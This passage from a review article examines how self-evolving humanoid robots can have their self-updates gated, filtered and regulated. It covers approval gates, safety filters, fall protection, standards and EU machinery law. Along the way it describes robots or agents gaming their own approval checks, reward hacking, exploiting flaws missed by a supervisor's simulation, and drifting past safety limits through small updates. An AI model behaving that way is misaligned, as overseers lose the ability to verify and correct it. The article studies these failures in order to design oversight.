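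Nguyen and colleagues add that someone has to work out why a robot scored poorly. Slow recovery may mean that the robot learns badly, or just that the change was difficult. They also warn that a robot that partly chooses its own tasks can score well on a fixed test by avoiding situations where it is likely to fail.

Each point on these curves also needs physical trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, calculates that 100 attempts at a task give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when the success rate is near 90 per cent. Measuring 20 skills this precisely on a real robot would take 2,000 attempts, or 133 robot-hours at four minutes each. A tester would have to repeat these attempts after every update to follow the curve.

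Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids, and call this the most important gap their survey identified. The closest they found, LIBERO, tests simulated robot arms on a sequence of tasks. The sequence matters because robots can forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. In LIBERO's tests, robots that were simply trained on each new task in turn learned later tasks better than robots trained with some purpose-built methods, but retained less of what they had learned before.

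The view that building the missing benchmark is mainly an engineering job seems optimistic. It rests on the tools researchers already have for copying real places into simulation and scoring robots automatically. Such a benchmark could compare learning methods under the same simulated changes, which would be a real advance. But it would have to simulate years of wear convincingly, and somebody would need to observe real robots for years to check that it did.

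## Can updates be approved before they take effect?

Years of observation in people's homes would show which updates to a robot were safe, but the manufacturer has to decide much sooner whether an update may run. The manufacturer could freeze the software once the robot has passed its safety tests, release only updates that pass further tests, or let the robot change itself freely within broad limits.

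### Freeze, approve or evolve

Freezing a robot's software after testing keeps the test results valid. If a tea-serving robot completes 3,000 pours without scalding anyone and its software never changes, those results still describe the program it runs a year later. The manufacturer pays for the tests only once. Owners, engineers and auditors know which version they are judging, and the robot can't get worse by misreading a frown or learning from a clumsy correction.

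But the tests covered a whole robot in particular surroundings, and the manufacturer can freeze only the software. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing. The robot can therefore become unsafe even if its software stays the same. For example, if its wrist loosens, it will keep pouring as if the wrist were new, and its vision network may not recognise a new glass kettle.

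Supporters of freezing can reply that technicians should service the robot regularly, and that it should stop whenever conditions differ from those in its tests. This is reasonable in a factory, where the company controls the lighting and replaces parts on schedule. In a home, the robot would have to detect such differences itself, and stopping can be unsafe, for example when it is holding a full kettle. Freezing also preserves any fault that the tests missed. Once engineers release a repair, someone has to decide whether it is safe, so in practice freezing becomes a form of approval with fewer updates, all written by people.

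The case for letting the robot evolve is that it can respond quickly and to its own circumstances. It could compensate for a loose wrist the same evening, instead of spilling water for weeks while a laboratory tests the correction. Feng and colleagues propose that a robot should choose the changes to its software and hardware that maximise

J − λ_S C_S − λ_H C_H, subject to R ≤ ε and C_S + C_H ≤ β.

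J is the performance the robot expects after the changes, C_S and C_H are the costs of changing its software and hardware, and λ_S and λ_H weight those costs. R is the risk after the changes, ε is the highest acceptable risk, and β is the total budget for change. The hardware must also stay within a set of safe configurations. Even this permissive proposal has a verifier check the limits before the changes take effect, though nobody has built the full system.

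In the closest experiment, *Learning Without Losing Identity* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm's planner and safety rules stayed fixed while its skills changed. To take effect, a new version of a skill only had to reach a minimum level of performance on recent tasks set aside for testing. Over 20 rounds, the average success rate on six tabletop tasks rose from 32.4 to 91.3 per cent, and the arm never broke its safety rules. The gain was large, but the skills started out poor, and the rules covered only the dangers their writers had thought of.

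A robot can obey every such rule and still become more dangerous. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, gives the example of a new gripping skill that squeezes 40 per cent harder and skips an optional alignment check. The force stays below the fixed limit, so the robot's safety software allows every grasp. But the robot now comes close to the limit more often, and its recovery procedure depended on the skipped check. Only a comparison of the new version with the old one would reveal this, and an approval process makes that comparison.

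### Five layers of protection

Nguyen and colleagues combine ideas from earlier research into five layers. An update must pass four tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources, and people can intervene throughout.

The easiest test to run is a limit on how far one update can change the robot. A small change is easier to check and reverse, and will probably do less harm if it is wrong. The limit can depend on how uncertain the robot's predictions are. After a technician fits a new gripper, for instance, the robot may make only small corrections to its grasp until it has practised and its predictions have improved. Researchers have tested related methods on physical humanoids, including one that learned to climb stairs with a training method that kept its exploration within safe limits. But that method constrained the training of a policy rather than a long series of updates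 that a deployed robot made to itself.

If the change is small enough, the robot first tries it in a physics simulator or a world model. This can catch a bad pour before the robot handles hot water. But the simulation relies on a model of the robot's body, so the check is least reliable for robots with worn parts, which may need updates most.

The third test is the rule that no update may worsen a protected set of safety measures. In symbols, it requires

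mⱼ(sₙ₊₁) ≥ mⱼ(sₙ) for every protected measure j,

where sₙ is the current version of the robot and sₙ₊₁ the proposed one. No known humanoid robot enforces this rule, and enforcing it literally would block almost everything. If an update leaves the robot exactly as safe as before, its measured score will still fall about half the time by chance, ignoring ties. With five independent measures, the chance that at least one of them falls is

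1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent.

The rule therefore needs a margin for error, and small losses of safety can fit inside that margin.

The fourth test compares the robot's new objectives with what its operator and user want. This matters most when the robot writes its own rewards. For example, the reward for a dry counter could teach it to let tea drip onto the floor. That update could pass all the earlier tests, because the change may be small, the simulated counter may stay dry, and the robot may still stop for hands. Nguyen and colleagues relate the fourth test to methods that train AI models on human feedback, but describe no experiment in which it was used to approve or reject a robot's updates.

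The last layer, which Nguyen and colleagues call the human envelope, lets people pause the robot's evolution, restore a version known to work, and lock components such as a tested walking controller while the rest of the robot keeps learning. It is the only layer that still works after the robot has adopted an update. Part of this layer could be automated. ShieldAgent, a system for software agents, turns written safety policies into rules that a computer can check, and it detected 90.1 per cent of violations. It checks an agent's actions, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a version for humanoids should also check proposed updates.

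### A gate tested in simulation

Qin and colleagues built an update gate for a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each of these three skills is a separate module with a written description of its inputs, permissions and recovery procedures. The gate makes four checks on every new version.

| Check | What it asks | How an update to the tea robot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the existing planner still use the skill? | The skill now expects the cup's height in millimetres, but the planner sends centimetres |
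| Policy | Do the current safety rules cover everything the skill may do? | The skill asks to control the motors directly |
| Behaviour | Does it run as steadily as the old version? | It succeeds more often but retries wildly after a miss |
| Recovery | Can the robot still stop, switch to another method or return to the old version? | It removes the step that puts the kettle down after an error |

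The new version then goes through a staged release. It first runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where the researchers add problems such as noise and delays. Next it runs in shadow mode, receiving the same live inputs as the old version but not controlling the arm. If the results are good enough, the new version takes control of the arm. The software keeps monitoring it, can restore the old version, and records the whole process for later audits.

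The main experiment compared this gate with two simpler policies over six rounds of upgrades. The researchers repeated it 15 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a simulation. These were the averages after the last round:

| Policy | Tasks completed | New versions that led to unsafe behaviour | Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
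| Keep the original skills | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every new version | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Use the gate | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The 60 per cent figure had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, as expected if each run scored either 0 or 100. The figure probably means that 9 of the 15 runs installed an unsafe version in the last round. With the gate, no run installed one in any round, and this difference is too large to put down to chance.

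The effect on performance is less clear. Installing every upgrade led to a success rate 5.5 percentage points higher than using the gate, but the difference could be due to chance, and Qin and colleagues estimate that they would need 25 to 30 runs to find out. On average, installing every upgrade added 7.4 points to the success rate of the original skills, while the gate added 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support their conclusion that the gate preserves most of the benefit of upgrading.

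Keeping the original skills therefore looks almost as good as using the gate. But the experiment did not include wear on the arm between rounds, which is the main reason not to freeze the skills.

The gate's first stage caught 18 of the 24 faulty versions in each run and accepted all 18 good ones. The faults it missed were slight, such as a small rise in unusual behaviour that stayed just under the threshold. Qin and colleagues report that shadow running or later monitoring caught them. Monitoring starts only when a version takes control, so any fault it caught had already reached the simulated arm.

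Shadow running was worth the extra step because it found problems that the sandbox had missed, which made up 40 per cent of those found by the two kinds of trial run. For example, the sandbox never detected unstable retrying, which appeared only with live timing. A physical robot has only one set of arms, so the design runs the shadow version in a parallel simulator. This shows which grip the new version would choose, but not how a real cup would respond to it.

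After an upgrade, the researchers disturbed the arm with noisy sensors, delayed movements or unfamiliar object positions, and rollback worked in about 80 per cent of cases (79.8 per cent in the abstract, 79.6 in the table of results). The other attempts failed even though the simulator could restore an earlier state instantly. A real robot might first have to put down whatever it was holding. The researchers also estimated that rollback would have worked only 58.3 per cent of the time without the recovery check before release. They calculated this from recordings of the full system instead of running the experiment again, but it supports checking that an update can be reversed before releasing it.

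All these results depend on faults the researchers planted. They designed most of the faulty versions to fail one of the four checks, and they acknowledge that this could make the checks look more effective than they are. Faults that arise when a robot trains itself may not fit any of the four categories. A VLA retrained as a single network also has no written list of permissions to compare. Qin and colleagues argue that the same questions apply to an entire new network, but they tested only separate skills.

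### Who judges the proposal?

A robot that both writes and judges its own updates can make the same mistake in both steps. If it wrongly treats any pour that leaves the counter dry as a good one, it will propose an update that keeps the counter dry and then approve the update for that reason. The robot's updates need a judge that has different information and that the robot cannot change.

*ETA* keeps tools, controllers and safety rules out of the proposing model's reach. The model may propose written guidance for later tasks, but the guidance cannot store fixed positions or tell the robot to skip a safety check. An update u takes effect only if

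Promote(u) = D(u) ∧ Q(u) ∧ R(u) ∧ H(u),

where ∧ means "and". D is an automatic check against the fixed rules, and Q is a review kept separate from the process that wrote the update. For R, the agent must succeed when it repeats the original task with the update. H compares the old and new versions on other tasks and requires an improvement with no new safety problems. The model writes its proposal without access to the evaluation results, which makes it harder to tailor the update to the test.

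No update passed all four gates in the paper's experiments with a simulated arm. One candidate was a playbook extracted from a successful attempt. It sounded sensible, but the agent succeeded in 1 of 30 new attempts with it and 4 of 30 without it, so the original success would have been a poor reason to approve it.

These experiments show that the gates can reject bad updates, but not that they would accept a good one. A gate that rejected everything would have produced the same result. The repeat test may also be too strict for an agent that rarely succeeds. If the agent's chance of success on the original task is also 4 in 30, an update that changes nothing will fail a single repeat about 87 per cent of the time, and many updates that help a little will also fail.

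A second AI model could do the judging. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind VLRLA) used a separate language model to supervise software agents that train themselves by inventing and solving coding and maths problems. The supervisor reviews the agent's tasks, reasoning, answers and test results, and points out errors and risks without supplying solutions. The software adds a summary of these comments to the agent's instructions for later rounds. The supervisor can only advise the agent and cannot block an update to its weights.

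It reduced the loss of safety, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The table shows results for two of the six models that Shi and colleagues trained.

| Measure and model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, R-Zero-8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| Reward hacking resisted, R-Zero-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
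| Attacks that succeeded, AZR-Coder-3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |

An attack here is an attempt to get the model to do something harmful. Resisting reward hacking means not repeating behaviour that earned good feedback before when it no longer serves the user. The larger model ended up safer on both measures than when it started, but the smaller one remained clearly more vulnerable to attacks than before it began training itself.

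An automated reviewer for robots may not need to see everything, since reviewing only 30 to 40 per cent of the material brought nearly the full benefit. Comments on test results also mattered far more than comments on the agent's plans or answers. For a robot, this suggests showing the reviewer what happened as well as the robot's account of what it meant to do.

A separate model may not be an independent judge. The supervisor and the agents in this study all came from the Qwen family of language models, so they may share blind spots. Shi and colleagues instruct the agents not to mislead the supervisor, and its comments don't count towards the agents' reward, so training doesn't directly reward them for pleasing it. If the supervisor decided which updates were kept, the agents would be under more pressure to please it. In Langlois and Everitt's simulated world, one learning method behaved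 well in the supervisor's simulation but exploited a flaw in the real task.

### How a gate lets danger through

Even a good gate will probably let a bad update through if the robot makes enough proposals. Suppose the tea robot proposes one update a week, one proposal in ten is dangerous, and the gate catches 75 per cent of the dangerous ones, like the first stage of the gate built by Qin and colleagues. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is

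1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.25)⁵² ≈ 73 per cent.

If the gate catches 95 per cent, the chance is still 23 per cent. A manufacturer can reduce it further by improving the tests or allowing fewer proposals.

Stricter thresholds catch more faults but can block useful updates. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the first stage caught every faulty version when the thresholds were tightened by 10 per cent, but only 37.5 per cent of them when the thresholds were relaxed by 10 per cent. In another test, the gate caught every faulty version but apparently rejected 54 per cent of the good ones in its most relaxed setting and 64 per cent in the setting for robots that share a room with people. (The paper calls these figures false acceptances, but its discussion treats them as rejections, which fits better with a gate that caught every fault.) Wrongly rejecting an update can also hurt people, for example if the update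 would have corrected for a robot's worn wrist.

A long series of small changes can be dangerous even if the gate judges each one correctly. Suppose the gate allows the robot to pour up to 2 per cent faster than its previous version. If every weekly update uses the full allowance, the speed after 35 weeks is

1.02³⁵ ≈ 2 times the original.

Small updates that each pass the approval gate can add up to a change that the gate would have rejected if the robot had proposed it all at once. Limiting the size of each update, as in Nguyen and colleagues' first layer, slows this drift but does not stop it.

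The remedy is to compare each proposed update with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. If the robot is never allowed to pour more than 10 per cent faster than the version that passed the original safety tests, the gate will reject the fifth weekly increase of 2 per cent. The maximum risk ε proposed by Feng and colleagues is also fixed, but a robot that starts well below this limit can still become more dangerous until it reaches the limit. Engineers would therefore need to track how much of the margin remains.

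A fixed reference can go out of date too, for example when a technician fits a new gripper, so someone has to decide when to replace it. If the robot could make that decision, it could reset the comparison every few updates and drift as before.

Updates that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Nguyen and colleagues warn that badly timed updates can destabilise a robot even when each one is acceptable, because its parts depend on one another. Suppose the tea robot's vision system places every cup one centimetre too far left. One update corrects the vision system, while another teaches the arm to aim one centimetre further right. Either update alone fixes the problem, but if the robot tests them separately and installs both, it will pour one centimetre too far right. The gate should therefore test the exact combination that will run. Alternatively, it could accept one update at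 a time and retest the others afterwards, though this would take longer.

The people who configure the gate can also make mistakes. Qin and colleagues list failures including wrongly set thresholds, monitors that miss slow changes, and rollback procedures that are documented but fail when needed. When the gate's result is uncertain, they recommend restricting the robot or requesting a review instead of letting the update through. The gate's settings need the same protection as the safety rules, since loosening a threshold can do as much damage as accepting a bad update.

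### Where people give approval

People set the rules in all these designs, but they rarely approve individual updates.

| Design | What decides on an update | Where people come in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four tests | They can pause, roll back or lock parts at any time | Separate methods tested, but not all five layers together |
| Qin and colleagues | Fixed checks and thresholds | Riskier updates need approval where people share the robot's space | Simulated arm with planted faults |
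| *Learning Without Losing Identity* | A minimum performance on recent tasks | They set the fixed safety rules | Simulated arm |
| *ETA* | Four gates run by software | They write the fixed rules, but the promotion rule has no human step | Simulated arm, where no update passed |
| Shi and colleagues | Nothing blocks the update | They write the supervisor's instructions | Coding and maths agents |
| Feng and colleagues | A verifier that checks risk and cost limits | Someone must set the limits, but the proposal has no separate approval step | None for the full design |

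Only Qin and colleagues include a human decision on particular updates, and they describe their model of that decision as simplified. It leaves out slow replies and disagreements between people with authority. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether human approval makes a gate safer.

If a tea-making robot has a fault that occurs once in a thousand pours, a person is unlikely to spot it by reading a page of test results. After approving a hundred updates marked "all tests passed", the reviewer may stop reading the results. Human reviewers are more useful for judging trade-offs that can't be settled by testing. An update might reduce spills but make an elderly owner wait twice as long for her tea, and someone has to judge whether fewer spills are worth the longer wait.

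It would make sense to let software accept small changes within a tested range and to require a person's approval for the rest. A person should also decide on changes to protected skills, rewards that the robot wrote for itself, and any new reference version. The robot must not control the software that sorts the updates, or it could label a change to a protected skill, such as how it grips a kettle, as a matter of preference.

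The manufacturer also has to decide what happens if nobody replies to a request for approval. Keeping the old version is sensible if the update would only help the robot make tea faster. If the update corrects for a worn wrist, the old version may be dangerous, and the robot should stop pouring hot water until someone replies.

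## Do fixed safety limits still work when the robot's behaviour changes?

A safety filter may keep a robot's arm from hitting someone even if a dangerous update passes every test and no reviewer objects. The filter is a separate controller between the policy and the motors that checks each command and replaces any that would break a fixed limit. It can be a few lines of arithmetic that engineers write, test and lock, although the policy may have billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

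A limit on how close the tea robot's arm may come to a hand still works after the policy changes. It can fail when the arm gets heavier or its brakes wear, and it doesn't stop the robot from serving tea that is too hot for the person drinking it.

### How a safety filter works

Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h for the safety margin that the robot has left. The robot is within its limits as long as h is zero or more. For an arm moving towards someone's hand, the margin could be

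h = d − v²/(2b) − r.

Here d is the distance to the hand, v is the arm's speed towards it, b is how hard the arm can brake, and r is a reserve distance. The middle term is the stopping distance. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the arm needs 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 metres to stop. With a reserve of 5 centimetres, it may move at that speed only while the hand is at least 15 centimetres away.

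The filter also limits how fast the margin may shrink, so that the arm slows down gradually. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give the rule for the simplest case, which amounts to

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now),

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. If α is 0.1 and the margin is 20 centimetres, the next command may reduce it to 18 centimetres but no further. A margin that starts at zero or above and always follows this rule can never become negative. If the policy's command follows the rule, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes the permitted command that is closest to the original.

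In this example, there is always a permitted command if the hand stays still. Under full braking, each centimetre the arm travels also shortens its stopping distance by a centimetre, so h stays the same. If the hand may move towards the arm, the formula needs another term.

### A new policy and a heavier arm

Suppose an update teaches the tea robot to reach for cups at 2 metres per second. Its stopping distance rises to 40 centimetres, so the filter makes it slow down once a hand is within 45 centimetres. The engineers don't have to give the filter any information about the update, because the formula uses the arm's speed regardless of what caused it.

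Now suppose the robot picks up a full kettle, and the extra weight halves its braking to 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.2 metres to stop, but the filter still uses the old figure and lets it travel at 1 metre per second until the hand is 15 centimetres away. Even if the arm then brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the hand at

√(1² − 2 × 2.5 × 0.15) = 0.5 metres per second.

The policy has not changed at all. The limit fails because the body model is out of date.

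AL-Sunni and colleagues tested this kind of failure on drones. In simulation, a drone carrying 30 per cent extra weight had to fly through five gates in winds that kept reversing. A filter that assumed no wind and no extra weight kept the drone clear of obstacles in only 12 of 26 runs, and the drone never reached its goal. The team's own filter holds 11,341 models of the drone, each with a different combination of wind, drag and load. At every step it finds the model that would have best predicted the drone's motion over the last tenth of a second, and uses it to apply the safety rule. With this filter, the drone reached its goal safely in all 26 runs.

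The results on a small real drone were similar. A fan pushed it towards an obstacle as it flew past. The drone broke the distance limit in six of eight runs with the fixed-model filter and in none with the adaptive one.

Engineers could instead always assume the worst case. For the tea robot, assuming the weaker braking would only widen the 15-centimetre limit to 25 centimetres. This approach works less well when many things can vary at once. In the drone simulation, a worst-case filter avoided every obstacle, but only because it sent the drone out of the arena within 0.35 seconds.

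The adaptive filter's guarantee also holds only if at least one of its models does not overestimate safety, the filter keeps using that model, and a permitted command exists. When the filters in the simulation found no permitted command, the software passed on the original one. This happened before every collision that AL-Sunni and colleagues observed with the three rival adaptive filters. A tea robot's filter would need a better fallback, such as full braking.

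A filter can still help when its model is outdated. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a learned filter on ground more slippery than its training data covered. At the lowest friction, the planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts without the filter and on 1 with it. With so few layouts, the difference could be due to chance. Engineers can also design a filter to tolerate some model error. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), such a filter kept a simulated humanoid's hand from hitting its torso and its feet from hitting each other.

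The filter must also detect where the hand is. If it gets the distance to the hand from the same vision network that the robot retrains, an update that stops the network recognising hands in oven gloves will remove those hands from the filter's calculation. The filter therefore needs its own sensors, or at least a vision network that the robot cannot change.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can also make a robot stop in the wrong place, repeat the same loop forever or wander off without limit. The tea robot might get stuck at a chair, holding a hot kettle, because its policy keeps steering forwards and the filter keeps stopping it. A new policy can cause new standstills, so engineers should test each update with the filter running. They should also test it in simulation with the filter off,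 since a policy that relies on the filter to avoid people is more dangerous when the filter's figures are wrong.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

For a robot arm bolted to a counter, the simplest emergency stop cuts the power and locks the brakes. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot would make it fall over, and it could land on the person who pressed the button. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for industrial robots that balance. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines them as robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power.

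Going limp also strains the robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a humanoid to fall, and switching off the force in its joints produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.

Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid for warehouses and factories, uses a Category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after the robot has slowed down, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over. This kind of stop depends on the software that keeps the robot balanced. If an update has damaged that software, pressing the button may make the robot fall, which is a good reason to lock the balance controller.

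Agility Robotics has added protections to its Digit robot over time. The third-generation Digit's only certified type of safety function was a remote emergency stop, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The company later added a separate safety controller that meets performance level d, the second highest of five grades of reliability. Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, detects people and moves aside, stops or sits down when they approach, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Sitting down makes sense because a seated robot has less far to fall. Tangermann cites the company's own description and a promotional video, not independent tests.

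### Falling with less damage

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still influence how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks. The first reads the robot's tilt and joint movements 50 times a second and predicts falls. When it detects a fall that the robot can't recover from, the second takes over from the walking policy and moves the limbs to soften the landing.

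In simulation, the predictor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds and wrongly flagged 0.06 per cent of stable moments. At 50 checks a second, that could mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds, if the errors were independent and the robot were always as unsteady as the deliberately disturbed robots in the test data. The predictor raised no false alarms when the team pushed a real robot gently enough for it to recover.

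Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, the protective policy reduced peak contact force by 68 per cent compared with letting the robot keep trying to walk. On the real robot, the peak impulse, which combines the force of an impact with how long it lasts, was 22 per cent lower than when the joints simply resisted movement.

SafeFall protects only the robot. Its training reward heavily penalises blows to the head and hands, which are expensive to replace, but does not account for bystanders. The robot learned to throw out its arms and twist its waist by up to 180 degrees, either of which could injure a child standing next to it. SafeFall also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it would offer little protection on a staircase.

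An update to the robot's walking can also make the predictor outdated. When Meng and colleagues gave the robot a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor, although the protective policy still worked and halved the peak contact force. A self-evolving robot that gradually changes its gait could therefore weaken its own fall protection without changing the protection software. Nguyen and colleagues treat SafeFall as a last line of defence against bad updates, but it would need to be tested again whenever the robot learned to walk differently.

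A software update cannot stop padding from working, though padding can wear out. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid wearing soft protectors fell and got up more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. The researchers made it slip, trip and lose power. These tests measured damage to the robot rather than injury to a person it might fall on.

### What the standards cover

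Technical standards set out which protections a robot needs and how to test them. ISO 10218 is the most established standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The new edition sorts robots into classes with matching safety functions and test methods, and adds cybersecurity requirements (*A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*).

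The standards for newer kinds of robot are at an earlier stage of development. In June 2026, ISO 25785-1, the standard for balancing industrial robots, was still a committee draft. It covers workplaces that keep the public out and excludes robots in homes, for which ISO refers manufacturers to ISO 13482, published in 2014. The replacement for ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting approval in June. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a set of rules common to industrial and service robots, was only a working draft.

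China has moved faster on standards for humanoids. Its first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend that a humanoid near people walk no faster than 0.5 metres per second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). A low speed limit also makes an outdated body model less dangerous. If the tea robot's arm moved at 0.5 metres per second and its braking were halved, it would need only 2.5 centimetres more to stop, which is within its 5-centimetre reserve.

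Many of the other figures in the Chinese standards measure ability, such as a success rate of at least 90 per cent when picking up rigid objects with one arm. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports an international standard that similarly tests how well walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. These tests are useful, but a robot that climbs stairs well can still endanger people nearby.

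Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Self-evolving robots pose a further problem because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, existing standards are written for machines whose behaviour doesn't change after certification. A manufacturer could certify the tea robot's safety filter and emergency stop, which stay fixed, but a certificate for how the robot pours could be out of date within a week, because the robot may have replaced its policy by then.

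### Hazards that depend on meaning

Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that if a robot has to rely on avoiding collisions, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. Some of those earlier decisions can hurt people even without a collision.

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where one resident asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath and another asks for water to take with her pills. Limits on speed, force and distance would still allow the robot to fill the bath with scalding water, as long as it moved slowly and touched nobody, or to bring someone else's pills and hand them over gently.

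Engineers could add a limit on temperature, such as

h = 43 − T,

where T is the water temperature in degrees Celsius. This would be reasonable for a bath, but a robot that applied it everywhere could never make tea. To choose the right limit, the robot has to recognise what the water is for and who will use it. That recognition comes from the same learned networks that the filter was supposed to guard against.

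Fixed safety limits are even harder to apply to medicine. Handing someone a tablet at eight o'clock may help them, while the same movement with another tablet at nine may cause an overdose. Whether it is safe depends on the prescription, what the person has already taken, and whether the robot has recognised the right person.

Recent tests suggest that robots still judge such hazards poorly. In simulated homes, the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested often carried out hazardous instructions, and Sima and colleagues' agent completed many tasks unsafely even though it had learned about hazards. Both teams chose dangerous tasks, so unsafe behaviour would probably be less frequent in an ordinary home. Google DeepMind's real robot closed a laptop with scissors inside, which a robot can do gently enough to stay within limits on speed and force.

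A safety function at performance level d should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Nobody has shown that a model's judgement about what is dangerous is anywhere near that reliable. It makes sense to use such a model as an extra check, but not to remove other protections because of it.

Some limits are better placed outside the robot. A thermostatic valve on the bath tap keeps its water from scalding anyone, whatever the robot has learned, and a locked dispenser can release one person's dose at the right time. The robot can't change either device through an update. A nurse could also confirm each medicine before the robot delivers it. These measures work only for dangers that someone has foreseen, and a robot that keeps learning new tasks will keep encountering new dangers. For example, the valve doesn't help if the robot learns to fill the bath from a kettle.

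### Filters that learn their own limits

Some limits are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot's policy spilled the contents of a bag while trying to lift it. The researchers used filters that learn from camera images which situations lead to a spill. One filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

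The main advantage of a fixed filter such as the stopping-distance formula is that it works for any policy. Learned filters also lose some of this advantage, because they are reliable only in situations similar to their training data. According to the study, such a filter is trained on the movements of a cautious safety policy but then used to check an ordinary policy that moves differently. Its estimates are therefore poor where accuracy matters most. An update to the tea robot's policy could make the filter less reliable even if nobody had changed the filter.

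The obvious remedy is to update the filter too, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that a self-evolving humanoid should learn and revise its limits. They describe one method that learns a control barrier function from examples of safe and unsafe situations and can revise it as new data arrive. Another method predicts where a person's hand will move, then widens the safety margin when the prediction is uncertain and narrows it when the prediction is more certain. The robot therefore doesn't have to stay needlessly far from people all the time.

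But overseers then have another changing part to check, and they were relying on it to contain mistakes in the others. Suppose the tea robot records every movement that hurt nobody as safe. After passing 10 centimetres from people's hands a hundred times, it could treat 10 centimetres as far enough and start trying 8. Experience would seem to support each reduction until someone moved unexpectedly.

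One way to limit this risk is to let the robot update its measurements but not its permissions. It could measure its own braking by practising stops with a full kettle when nobody is nearby. If it takes 0.2 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, its braking is

b = 1²/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5 metres per second squared,

and the filter can use that figure at once. Only a person could reduce the reserve or change what counts as harm. The adaptive drone filter makes a similar separation, because it switches between models of the drone while the required distance from obstacles stays fixed.

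Measurements can also loosen a limit, for example if a faulty sensor makes the braking seem stronger than it is. The robot could therefore be allowed to tighten its limits by itself but need approval to loosen them, even after a technician has repaired its brakes. This rule is cautious, but a filter that can only become stricter may eventually keep the robot too far away to hand anyone a cup, and an owner who finds her robot useless may look for a way to switch the filter off.

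## What does the law require of machines that change after they are sold?

From 20 January 2027, a company that lets a robot's safety filter keep learning will need an outside body to approve that filter before it can sell the robot in the European Union. This rule is in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The regulation's definitions do not mention robots, but *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that most robots qualify as machinery. The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

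The Machinery Regulation may not cover a tea robot sold for home use, because it excludes household appliances that already come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. That exclusion could include a domestic robot with Wi-Fi. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation would then apply. It lists a product's ability to evolve and learn as a factor in judging its safety, but does not require outside approval. If the manufacturer sold the same robot to cafés, the Machinery Regulation would apply, even though the risk of scalding is the same.

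### What the Machinery Regulation demands

The Machinery Regulation sets several duties for robots that learn. Each could miss something that matters in a café.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | What the duty could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Include hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, as part of the robot's intended evolution | A habit nobody foresaw, such as skipping the check for hands |
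| Task and movement limits | Keep the robot from acting outside its defined task and movement space | A scald during an ordinary pour in the usual place |
| Changes to settings | Prevent the robot and its operators from changing settings or rules, even during learning, where this could create a hazard | A change that nobody recognises as hazardous |
| Records | Keep data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems for one year, and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload | The recordings that taught an ordinary policy to pour from higher up |
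| Correction | Make it possible at all times to correct the robot so that it stays safe | Who makes the correction, and how quickly |
| Communication | Where relevant, have the robot tell operators what it is going to do and why | What the robot has learned since yesterday |

The robot must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any modification to its software. This would at least help the café's owner find out that the robot has changed.

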